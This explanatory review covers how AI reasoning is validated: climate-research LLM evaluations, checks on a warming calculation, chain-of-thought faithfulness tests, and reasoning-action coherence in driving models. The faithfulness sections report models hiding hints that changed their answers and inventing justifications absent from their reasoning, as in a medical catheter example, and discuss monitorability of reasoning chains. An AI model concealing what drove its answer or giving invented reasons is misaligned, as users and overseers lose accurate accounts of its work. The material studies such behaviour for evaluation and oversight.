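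Lu also had the models summarise the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.22 for word overlap with the IPCC's own conclusions, while o3-mini and GPT-4o both scored 0.14. GPT-4o rated the summaries for faithfulness to the evidence, relevance and appropriate confidence, and every average fell between 4.74 and 4.98. Ratings this similar hardly distinguish good summaries from poor ones, and some of the summaries were GPT-4o's own. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task was easier than writing a real assessment, because the IPCC's experts had already selected and interpreted the evidence.

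### Causes, trade-offs and uncertainty

A summary of climate research often has to explain how one thing causes another. For *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had nine language models fill in the steps between cause and effect in 276 pairs taken from discussions on Reddit and X. One chain linked rich countries to climate change through waste, methane from landfills and the build-up of greenhouse gases.

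The researchers then asked the models about each link separately. The models confirmed most of the links, but they also confirmed about half of them when the researchers reversed cause and effect. Some of these answers were correct, because climate processes can form loops. For example, warming melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Rewording the question from "does A cause B" to "is B caused by A" also changed between 9 and 24% of the answers for the original links and up to 51% for the reversed ones. Asking a model to confirm its own causal claims is therefore a poor check.

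Ten communication students, whom Allein and colleagues describe as argumentation experts, judged 36 of the chains, four students to each chain. The majority found every link causal in 27 of them. But the students agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, and their verdicts differed from the language models' on half the chains. Because they had no training in climate science, they could mainly judge whether a chain was plausible. The chains also don't give the size of each effect. For example, landfills emit methane and methane warms the climate, but the chain doesn't show how much of the warming comes from landfills.

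Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science*, measured whether models discuss trade-offs and uncertainty. Their language model, Fuxi-Climate, answers climate questions but does not simulate the climate. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on a large collection of texts, including climate reports and research papers, and on 19,110 questions with expert-approved answers. They gave it 220 open-ended tasks on subjects such as cutting emissions and preparing for climate risks.

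Each answer received a score from 0 to 2 for how it treated uncertainty. If the question is how high to build a sea wall, an answer that assumes a single figure for sea-level rise gets 0, one that adds that the figure is uncertain gets 1, and one that compares walls for a small and a large rise gets 2. Fuxi-Climate built uncertainty into its analysis, scoring 2, in 104 of the 220 tasks (47%). On a similar scale for trade-offs, it compared alternatives and their consequences in 99 tasks (45%).

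Fuxi-Climate did better on both standards than the other models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but more than half of its answers fell short of each one. The scale also measures only whether an answer covers uncertainty, not whether it does so correctly, so an answer could compare two walls using the wrong sea levels for both and still score 2.

### Six checks on one calculation

A short chain shows what a reviewer can check:

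1. Carbon dioxide rises from 420 to 560 parts per million (ppm).
2. This adds 5.35 × ln(560/420) = 1.54 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface.
3. For each kelvin of warming, the Earth loses another 1.2 watts per square metre to space.
4. The Earth therefore eventually warms by 1.54 ÷ 1.2 = 1.3 K.

The formula in step 2 is a standard approximation, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number in step 3 is the feedback parameter. It combines the effects of everything that changes how much energy the Earth gains or loses as it warms, including clouds, water vapour and ice.

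It makes sense to begin with checks that are mostly mechanical and leave expert review until last, so that experts don't spend their time on errors a program could find:

1. Trace the data. The reviewer finds the source, version, period and unit of every number. Here, 420 ppm matches measurements from the early 2020s, and 560 ppm is twice the pre-industrial level. For an analysis by ClimateAgent, the reviewer would read the download script that actually ran. This check misses errors in the dataset itself and later misuse of the right data.
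2. Re-run the code. Starting again from the original data exposes missing files, numbers that someone edited by hand and results from an older version of the script. It misses code that gives the same wrong answer every time. If the model had used a base-10 logarithm in step 2, for example, every run would give 0.67 watts per square metre and 0.6 K.
3. Check units and conservation laws. The units in step 4 do reduce to kelvin, and the extra energy the warmer Earth loses equals the extra heating. This check could catch a global analysis in which more water falls as rain and snow than evaporates, year after year. It misses the wrong logarithm, because 0.67 ÷ 1.2 has the right units and balances too.
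4. Compare the result with observations and several climate models. This exposes the wrong logarithm. For a full doubling of carbon dioxide, the faulty code gives 1.3 K, whereas the IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5 K. The comparison misses errors that the climate models share, and many of them share code and assumptions. A simulation can also match past temperatures because two errors cancel out, such as too much warming from greenhouse gases and too much cooling from airborne particles.
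5. Vary the assumptions. The reviewer repeats the calculation with other plausible values and methods to see which ones change the result. This misses any assumption that nobody thinks to vary. The chain assumes, for instance, that the feedback parameter stays constant as the Earth warms.
6. Ask experts. They can judge whether the calculation answers the question. The chain gives the eventual warming, which takes centuries to develop, so it would mislead a city that wanted to know about 2060. Experts can still miss a well-presented error, especially if they share the assumption behind it.

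The reviewer has to repeat the earlier checks after any correction. The first two checks require the scripts and intermediate results. EarthLink provides these along with its reasoning steps, and Guo and colleagues call this openness a prerequisite for trustworthy use in science.

### How much depends on the feedback parameter

The fifth check matters most for this chain. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives a central estimate of 1.16 for the feedback parameter (written as −1.16 in the report because the feedback removes energy). The table shows step 4 repeated with values across the IPCC's range.

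| Feedback parameter, in watts per square metre per kelvin | Place in the IPCC's range | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | Upper end of the very likely range | 0.9 K |
| 1.54 | Upper end of the likely range | 1.0 K |
| 1.16 | Central estimate | 1.3 K |
| 0.78 | Lower end of the likely range | 2.0 K |
| 0.51 | Lower end of the very likely range | 3.0 K |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and a solver would accept all five conclusions. Yet the highest result is more than three times the lowest. Much of the uncertainty comes from clouds, which both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

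The constant in the heating formula affects the result much less than the 1.2 does, so it is less important for a reviewer to check. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report puts the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, while the formula gives 3.71. With the report's figure, step 2 gives 1.63 instead of 1.54 watts per square metre, and the warming rises only from 1.3 to 1.4 K.

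Other evidence rules out some of the more extreme results. The IPCC also considered warming since the 19th century and climates of the distant past when it estimated that a doubling very likely causes between 2 and 5 K of warming. A rise from 420 to 560 ppm is about 0.415 of a doubling on the logarithmic scale:

ln(560/420) ÷ ln(2) = 0.415

This gives a range of 0.8 to 2.1 K, narrower than the range from the feedback parameter alone. A good chain of reasoning would include that range along with the 1.3 K and show where the range comes from.

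### Projections that nobody can check in time

Nobody can test the warming calculation repeatedly, the way a carmaker can repeat a braking test a thousand times. If carbon dioxide kept rising by about 2.5 ppm a year, it would take 56 years to go from 420 to 560 ppm, and the oceans would continue to warm for centuries afterwards. The engineers who designed the flood wall in the earlier example could not have waited that long to check the calculation.

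Even once the outcome is known, it might not show whether a climate projection was sound. Most projections depend on a scenario for future emissions, and if emissions turn out differently, the outcome doesn't directly test the projection. Natural variations, such as the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, also make individual years and decades warmer or cooler than the long-term trend.

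Researchers therefore use substitutes such as hindcasts, in which they apply a method to an earlier period, using only data from before it, and compare the result with what happened. This works well for a program with fixed inputs, but the outcome is probably in a language model's training data. Wang and colleagues tried to limit the effect of this by scoring problems from 2025 separately. When ClimAgent ran on GPT-4o, it scored 8.92 on problems from 2000 to 2024 and 8.47 on those from 2025. On two other models, it scored slightly higher on the 2025 problems. These figures show little sign of memorisation, but they measure the quality of reports, not the accuracy of projections.

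A simulated future is harder for a language model to memorise than the observed climate record. A tester can choose one climate model and treat its output as the real world. The language model receives the past simulated by that climate model and complete runs from the others, and has to project the hidden future. The tester can score the projection immediately and repeat the test with a different climate model as the real world. Success shows that the analysis works in simulated worlds, but not that any of them warms at the same rate as the Earth.

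Past climates provide evidence about the real Earth. Ice ages, for instance, show how strongly temperatures responded to large changes in greenhouse gases and ice cover. But researchers infer those temperatures from indirect evidence such as ice cores and sediments, and feedbacks may have been stronger or weaker in a colder world.

To use an emergent constraint, researchers look for a relationship across many climate models between something they can observe today and the warming each model projects. They then use the observed value to narrow the projections. EarthLink derived the formula for one such method from the literature and applied it to cities including Bangkok, Delhi and London for 2041 to 2060. Guo and colleagues found that EarthLink's code closely matched scripts by experts, which is good evidence that it implemented the method correctly. The narrower range could still be wrong,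 because a relationship across climate models may not hold for the real climate.

The consequences of warming for people are even harder to check, because they also depend on future economies and policies. To estimate them, EarthLink simulates ten experts for each topic, including, for example, an agricultural scientist and an environmental scientist, and combines their positive and negative assessments into a score from −1 to 1. Guo and colleagues call this analysis illustrative. Agreement among the ten experts would add little support for the estimate, because the same kind of language model simulates all of them.

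## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A reviewer who traces the data behind a climate analysis, re-runs its code and finds nothing wrong may still not know whether the model reached its conclusion for the reasons it wrote down. Testing this requires an experiment, and researchers use five kinds on text models. One adds a hint to the question, and the other four, called intervention tests, edit the model's chain of thought.

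In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for example by always putting the right option in the same position. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models' chains of thought never mentioned the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the chains of thought of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied widely by task.

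### Planting a hint

Suppose a tester gives a model the earlier stopping-distance problem for a dry road, and the model writes this chain:

1. Before the brakes take hold, the car covers 14 × 0.5 = 7 metres.
2. While braking, it covers 14² ÷ (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres.
3. The total is 7 + 16.3 = 23.3 metres.

The tester then asks the question again, adding that a professor of engineering believes the answer is 16.3 metres. If the model now answers 16.3, the hint probably changed the answer. The tester checks whether the new chain includes the professor's opinion as a reason. If the chain contains only an argument that the reaction time doesn't count, it is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer.

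The hint score is the share of moved answers for which the model admits in its chain that it used the hint. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with and without a hint. The answer switches to the hinted one in 300 cases, and 120 of those chains contain an admission:

hint score = 120 ÷ 300 = 40%

Some of these answers would have switched anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To estimate how many, the tester runs the questions again without the hint and counts how often the answer moves to the one the hint would have named. It is better still to add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, since any change to a prompt can affect the answer. Suppose this gives 50 chance switches, so the hint moved about 250 answers. If none of the 50 came with an admission, the corrected score is:

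120 ÷ 250 = 48%

The assumption is plausible, because a model that the hint did not influence has nothing to admit. But a model might cite the professor to support an answer it would have given anyway. If it did so in all 50 cases, only 70 admissions would remain, and the score would be 70 ÷ 250 = 28%.

The tester needs to rule out two other explanations. The hint may have led the model to reconsider and find a good independent reason for its answer, which is most likely when the hinted answer is right. The chain of thought may also show the hint's influence indirectly, in words that the tester's detector misses.

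### Editing the chain

The tester cuts the chain short by removing everything after step 1 and having the model answer at once. If the answer is still 23.3, the model did not need to write out steps 2 and 3. It may have done the remaining calculation inside its layers or reproduced the answer from its training data. It may still use those steps when they are present. If the answer changes, the missing steps probably mattered, although forcing an immediate answer may also have affected the result.

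The tester inserts an error by changing the 7 metres in step 1 to 10, then lets the model continue. A model that relies on this step should answer 26.3. Wang and colleagues' small arithmetic models followed an altered step in this way when they were faithful. If the answer stays at 23.3, the model either did not use the step or corrected the error without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the right length, 13, without stating a correction. An answer of 40 would also be hard to interpret, because the edit changed the answer but not to the value that the arithmetic requires. The tester should therefore count only answers that match the altered step as evidence that the model used it.

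A tester can paraphrase a step without changing its meaning. Step 1 might become "the car moves seven metres during the half-second delay". The answer should stay the same. If it changes, the tester first has to check that the paraphrase kept the meaning. If it did, the original wording may have carried information that a reader can't see. A stable answer is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that ignores its chain will also keep the same answer.

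In the filler test, the tester replaces the chain with meaningless text of the same length, such as a row of dots. If the model still answers 23.3, it did not need the content of the chain. It may still have needed the length, since every extra token gives a model more computation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which filler let models solve problems they had previously failed. To separate the effects of content and length, the tester can compare the filler results with results from no chain. If the answer gets worse with filler, the content probably mattered, but the dots may also have disrupted the model because they are unlike anything in its training.

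That last problem affects every edit, because the model probably would not have written the edited text itself. Barez and colleagues call it an open challenge to separate the effect of a missing reason from the effect of strange text. As controls, the tester can run the unedited chain several times to measure ordinary variation, and use the paraphrase to see how much the model reacts to harmless edits.

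### Answers without any chain

The most drastic cut removes the whole chain of reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with four models on 100 school mathematics problems. The share of chains whose answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning was 54% for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini-3-flash.

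DeepSeek's result is the easiest to interpret. The model solved 98% of the problems with a chain, and its answer stayed the same without one for 56%. It therefore needed the chain for at least 42% of the problems, since its answers to those must have been wrong without it. The chain was unnecessary for the 56% where the answer stayed the same, but the model may still have used it.

The score counts any changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, even if the model failed to give a readable answer without the chain. Claude's score also rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. The procedure scores each chain separately, so the number of chains should barely affect the average. The jump suggests a measurement problem more than a change in how Claude reasons.

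### Hint scores for twelve models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the broadest hint test of 2026, covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models come from nine families and include DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs.

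Five of the six hints were sentences or tags in the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers. The sixth reordered the options to put the wrong one first. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main scores.

Young used two detectors. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer, which gave an overall hint score of 69.7%. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and only chains with no such phrase went to a panel of three language models. This method gave an overall score of 82.6%. The table shows both scores for each hint.

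| Hint | Moved answers | Score from Claude Sonnet 4 | Score from phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

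The professor's opinion has the second-lowest score with one detector and the highest with the other. Both detectors may have read the chains correctly, because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an admission, but a judge looking for dependence may not. According to Young, a companion study of the same cases found agreement between detectors as low as 0.06 for this hint, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

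With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Some models' rankings changed considerably between the two detectors, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh with one detector and first with the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think came third and ninth. A developer who chose a model by its hint score could therefore choose a different one depending on the detector.

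The wording of the hints also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in a 2025 Anthropic study that used the same six categories of hint. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition of an admission and possible updates to the model. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same hints and detector.

Young describes no correction for answers that switched by chance. The models ran at a setting that reduces random variation, but an added sentence can still change an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. About 6.7% of MMLU's official answers are also wrong, so a few of the hints may have pointed to the right option. If the models mostly didn't admit to using the hint in these cases, the true hint scores are somewhat higher than the reported ones.

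### What the model leaves out of its answer

Many products show users the answer but hide the chain. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same set of runs to find out how much information users miss as a result. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, Young searched the chain and the answer text separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
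|---|---|---|
| Chain and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A mention of the hint appeared in 88% of the reasoning chains but in 33% of the answers. The gap varies greatly between models. A mention appeared in the chain but not the answer in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, but many consisted of a single letter. The prompt asked the model to select one option, so a longer answer was not required.

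Invented reasons are a more serious problem. On a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's chain contained a medical argument for one option, but the model gave the hinted option instead. Its answer justified that choice by saying that diluted urine leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter, an argument that appeared nowhere in the chain. A doctor who saw only the answer would read a medical explanation for a choice the model had copied from the hint.

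The word search misses paraphrases, which is why Young calls it conservative, but it also counts ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" as signs of an admission, so the 88% may be too high. When Claude Sonnet 4 classified nearly the same cases, the share of admissions was 70%. Depending on the detector, the chain contained no admission in between 12% and 30% of cases.

### Why asking about hints is a poor test

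In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, a much lower figure. It counts all trials with a hint, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it isn't a hint score. There is less reason for an explanation to mention a hint that did not affect the answer.

When Mehta told the models to look for hints, they mentioned one in every trial of the main experiment. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Some of these false reports may come from the detector, which searched for words such as "hint" and "note that", so it would have counted "I see no hints" as a report of one. Mehta did not check the detector against human judgements.

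The instruction also changed the models' behaviour. In a separate comparison, models followed the misleading hint in 29.5% of trials without the instruction and in 53.2% with it. A tester who wants to know how a model normally behaves should not tell it to look for hints. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed the hint is no better, because the question suggests the answer. Nearly all the models' replies to that question were yes.

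### Measuring how steps depend on each other

A hint test covers only influences the tester has thought of. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look instead for hidden dependence inside the chain. A language model first identifies which earlier steps each step needs. In the stopping-distance chain, step 3 needs steps 1 and 2, while step 2 needs only the question. The researchers then compute the tested model's probabilities for each step given all the earlier steps, given only the needed ones, and given the question alone.

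The needed steps shift these probabilities by some amount, and the remaining steps may shift them further. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the total shift that comes from steps the argument does not need:

unfaithfulness = shift from other steps ÷ (shift from needed steps + shift from other steps)

If the needed steps account for a shift of 0.9 and the others for 0.1, the score is 10%. The units cancel out. (The researchers measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.)

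They applied the method to five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. To check that the score detects hidden influences, they showed each model its own earlier answer, presented as an expert's opinion, and told it not to mention this. In another version, they gave it an outline of its earlier reasoning. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B. The first two columns give the score for the answer alone, and the last two for the whole response.

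| Dataset | Answer, normal prompt | Answer, with secret answer | Whole response, normal prompt | Whole response, with secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 3.1% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 2.9% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine several facts) | 5.5% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

The scores rose in the expected places, but mostly by only one to three percentage points, so they are better suited to comparing large groups of chains than to catching a single unfaithful one. The score alone also may not show how little a chain matters. A total shift of 0.01 can give the same 10% as a total shift of 1, although the model hardly uses its chain in the first case, so a tester should report the total as well.

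Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so accuracy can't replace a faithfulness test. The model tended to be less certain of its less faithful answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Training aimed at faithfulness made little difference. On MATH, a smaller Qwen model scored 19.8% after standard training and 19.7% after faithfulness training, a difference well within the margin of error. A combined method that also removed unnecessary steps lowered the score to 18.3%, which was still above the 17.3% the model scored before any of this training.

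### The dispute over what these results mean

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation unless further tests support it. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal process. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did. Part of their argument is that a model can follow many paths to an answer at once, while a chain describes only one. When finding the square root of 144, a model might both recognise that 144 is 12 × 12 and compute the root, so deleting either step from the chain would leave the answer at 12. They still recommend chains for communication and monitoring.

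In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded to findings of this kind with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which argues that a chain of thought stays informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A model can copy a professor's answer without mentioning the professor, but if a calculation is too long to complete inside its layers, it has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

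The 2026 results support Barez and colleagues on explanation. Even the model that Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, scored highest did not mention the hint in a tenth of the answers that the hint changed. A high score for one kind of hint is also weak evidence of a high score for another. With the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.4% for the hint about the grader and 24.2% for the professor's opinion.

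The hint results do not refute METR's claim, because following a hint requires no chain. Two other results give the claim some support: DeepSeek needed a chain for at least 42 of Mehta's 100 problems, and at least 74% of the dependence between steps in Qwen3-30B's normal responses ran through the steps necessary to the argument. But a chain that the model needs can still contain unnecessary steps. When Liu and colleagues removed the steps that did not lead to the answer and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten comparisons. A needed chain can also omit something that influenced the answer. None of these studies tests METR's claim directly by comparing hint scores on problems that a model can solve without a chain with scores on problems that it can't.

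METR's standard is enough for a monitor if tests have shown that the model needs its chain of thought for the task, but it is not enough for an investigator. A model is more likely to need its chain of thought for a long calculation of future warming than for a one-word confidence level on a climate finding, which it can choose without writing anything first. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to repeat such tests for each new model.

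### What a validator should run

For a model that helps with climate research, a validator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions like those the model will receive in use, and hints like the influences it will meet there, such as a figure in an earlier report or the user's own opinion.
2. Ask each question without a hint, with the hint, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The third run gives the number of chance switches.
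3. Score the moved answers with two different detectors. Have two people label about 200 of them without seeing the detectors' verdicts, and report how often each detector agrees with the people.
4. Take 400 chains written without hints. Run each one unedited, cut short, with an error in a step that the answer depends on, paraphrased, and replaced by filler. This takes 2,000 runs.
5. Set the pass marks before looking at any results.

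The number of questions depends on how often the hint works. About 385 moved answers are enough to estimate a hint score to within five percentage points:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384

In *Lie to Me*, hints changed between 20 and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. At those rates, the validator needs roughly 860 to 1,900 questions for each type of hint. Weaker hints require more questions. For example, the claim that the model had given the answer before changed only 11% of answers, so testing it would take about 3,500.

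Suppose the model discloses the hint in 366 of the 385 answers that the hint changed, or 95%. Given chance variation, the true rate is probably between 92% and 97%. This shows that this version of the model usually discloses this type of influence on similar questions. If the model's answers also change to match the errors inserted into its reasoning, the model relies on the steps that the validator altered. Neither result shows that the stated reasoning includes every important influence, because the validator tested only the influences in the plan.

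The remaining 5% matter if an analysis later turns out to be wrong and someone wants to know why. The chain of thought from that analysis could be one of the unfaithful ones, so the investigator should repeat the test on that case. If the user had mentioned an expected result, for example, the investigator can run the analysis 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it, then compare the conclusions.

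## Testing whether a vehicle acts on its stated reasoning

A tester can compare the final answer from a text model's reasoning with another answer. A driving model's reasoning ends in a decision in words, but the car then follows a numerical path, which the model may also compute directly from the images.

A tester therefore needs to measure both reasoning-action coherence and the reasoning chain's influence on the car's path. Coherence can be measured from just a record of the chain and the car's movement, but measuring influence requires an intervention test.

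A car can do well on either measurement and badly on the other. The car that braked because of a van's brake lights was coherent, although its chain had no influence on the braking. A car that follows its chain closely can look incoherent if the chain still includes an instruction to slow down when the car has almost stopped.

### Deciding whether words and a path agree

Phrases such as "maintain speed" are ambiguous, so any measure of coherence between reasoning and action needs a rule for interpreting them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, translates both the chain of reasoning and the car's commanded speed into sets of plausible actions, chosen from accelerating, maintaining speed and decelerating.

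Suppose a car is travelling at 3 metres per second, its chain contains "maintain speed", and its controller receives a target of 3.1 metres per second. The rule works as follows:

1. Interpret the chain. Below 5 metres per second, the rule takes "maintain speed" to mean building up to a normal driving speed. The chain's set contains only "accelerate".
2. Interpret the command. The speed changes by (3.1 − 3) ÷ 3, or 3.3%. An increase of up to 10% is too small to classify with confidence, so the command's set contains "maintain" as the main reading and "accelerate" as an alternative.
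3. Compare the sets. Under the relaxed rule, one shared action is enough. Both sets contain "accelerate", so the chain and the command agree. Under the strict rule, the main readings have to match. They are "accelerate" and "maintain", so the chain and the command disagree.

It seems odd that the strict rule counts a disagreement here, because the car does almost exactly what the words suggest. The relaxed rule is also sensitive to small differences. If the target were 2.9 metres per second, the command's set would be "maintain" and "decelerate", and the relaxed rule would count a disagreement too. Nguyen and colleagues report the relaxed results because they are more stable.

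This affects the study's results. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the commands from both Alpamayo versions tested were almost always within the 10% margin, whether the chain called for speeding up or slowing down. The controller may be partly responsible. If each target applies to the next tenth of a second, a car at 3 metres per second would have to accelerate at more than 3 m/s² to leave the margin. ORION, the other model in the study, drove with a different controller, so the differences in coherence between it and Alpamayo do not come from the models alone.

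Nguyen and colleagues average the results over each metre of road instead of over time. A car produces 100 readings during a ten-second wait at a red light but only 20 during two seconds of driving, so an average over time would mostly describe waiting.

### What the chains missed and invented

VLADriveBench uses the CARLA driving simulator. Nguyen and colleagues built 18 set-ups, each with one critical feature. Seven have a pedestrian, two have a stopped car, six have a traffic light and three have a stop sign. The pedestrians stand in the lane, walk along it or cross it, and some of those crossing are out of the way before the car arrives. There is no other traffic and the weather is clear. Each model drove every set-up three times.

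ORION, an open driving model, was trained on data from the CARLA simulator, so the simulator's images resemble its training data. Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 were trained on real recordings, but NVIDIA's licence terms prevented the researchers from testing them on similar recordings.

Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled each chain by majority vote, with access to what was actually on the road and where. They recorded the action the chain stated, whether it mentioned the critical feature, the colour it gave for a traffic light, and any made-up details. A person independently labelled 200 chains and agreed with the models at a level of at least 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

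The table shows the share of chains with each fault when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the critical feature.

| Fault in the chain | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane missed | 75% | 25% | 24% |
| Stopped car in the lane missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Red light missed | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Stop sign missed | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Something invented, with a pedestrian in the lane | 60% | 20% | 18% |
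| Something invented, with a stopped car in the lane | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the objects that ORION hallucinated were other vehicles. The researchers excluded a car that it habitually placed 30 metres ahead, and its figures would be even worse with that car included. ORION's three-part chains also contradicted themselves in 14.3% of the 126 cases that the researchers inspected by hand, compared with under 0.2% for Alpamayo.

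A mention can also be wrong. Within 10 metres of a red light, 86% of ORION's chains mentioned the light, but only 54% of those gave the right colour. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figures were 89% and 87%. Not every omission is a fault. Alpamayo 1.5's chains often stopped mentioning a car in the next lane as it came closer, which may have been sensible because the car wasn't in the way.

### A coherent model that ignores the meaning of its chain

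ORION's reasoning chains agreed with its commands in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 13 to 100%. ORION's chains and commands agreed more often in most situations, but Alpamayo 1.5 did better near stop signs and with pedestrians in the lane. Alpamayo's agreement was lowest, at 13%, when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in the lane. It had begun to brake early and was already crawling, while its chain still called for braking.

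On coherence alone, ORION's chain looks like a better guide to its driving than Alpamayo's. Before replacing the chains, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the replacement procedure itself would change the predicted path. They converted each model's own chain to text and back, then inserted it the same way as the replacements. Alpamayo's path didn't change, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres over three seconds, which they attribute to rounding in the graphics hardware.

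The table shows how different reasoning chains affected ORION on an empty city street with a green light. The middle column gives the change in the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds. The last column comes from closed-loop tests, in which the car drove with the inserted chain at every step.

| Chain inserted into ORION | Change in planned distance | Average speed in closed loop |
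|---|---|---|
| ORION's own chain (control) | 0 m | 6.5 m/s |
| A pedestrian blocks the lane, so stop | +0.19 m | 8.2 m/s |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m | 8.2 m/s |
| A chain ORION once wrote when it braked | −0.43 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The same chain with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each part | −3.72 m | 3.5 m/s |

Orders to stop made the car go faster. The reasoning chain that made it brake describes a clear road and recommends keeping the current speed, and this chain was just as effective with its words in random order. Repeating a single word had a far stronger effect than any sensible text, and the effect generally grew with the number of repetitions.

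ORION's chain therefore influences the path, but the chain's meaning doesn't. The high coherence probably arises because the chain and the path both depend on the same images. A tester who had only deleted the chain, or replaced it with filler, might have seen the path change and concluded that ORION follows its reasoning. The shuffled version rules out that conclusion, and adding it to a test takes almost no extra work.

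### A less coherent model that responds to meaning

Alpamayo 1.5 changed its planned path in the direction consistent with the reasoning. On the same empty street, a chain of reasoning about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A chain about a clear road and the need to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The path changed in the same directions on an empty suburban road.

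These are small changes. For a car that slows at a constant rate, the lost distance is half the deceleration times the square of the time, so:

deceleration = 2 × 0.39 ÷ 2² = 0.2 m/s²

A driver would barely notice that, but the effect built up in closed-loop tests. After 5.9 seconds with the chain about a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 had covered 20 metres less than with its own chains, probably because the car was already moving more slowly, and had been recently, when each new path began. Reinserting its own chain made a difference of 0.6 metres, which may be due to chance. The order to accelerate made no clear difference in these tests.

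The researchers also put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a chain describing a clear road at every step. Without the inserted chain, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the obstacle every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the chain can override the model's visual input if the obstacle is visually weak, but not if the obstacle dominates the image.

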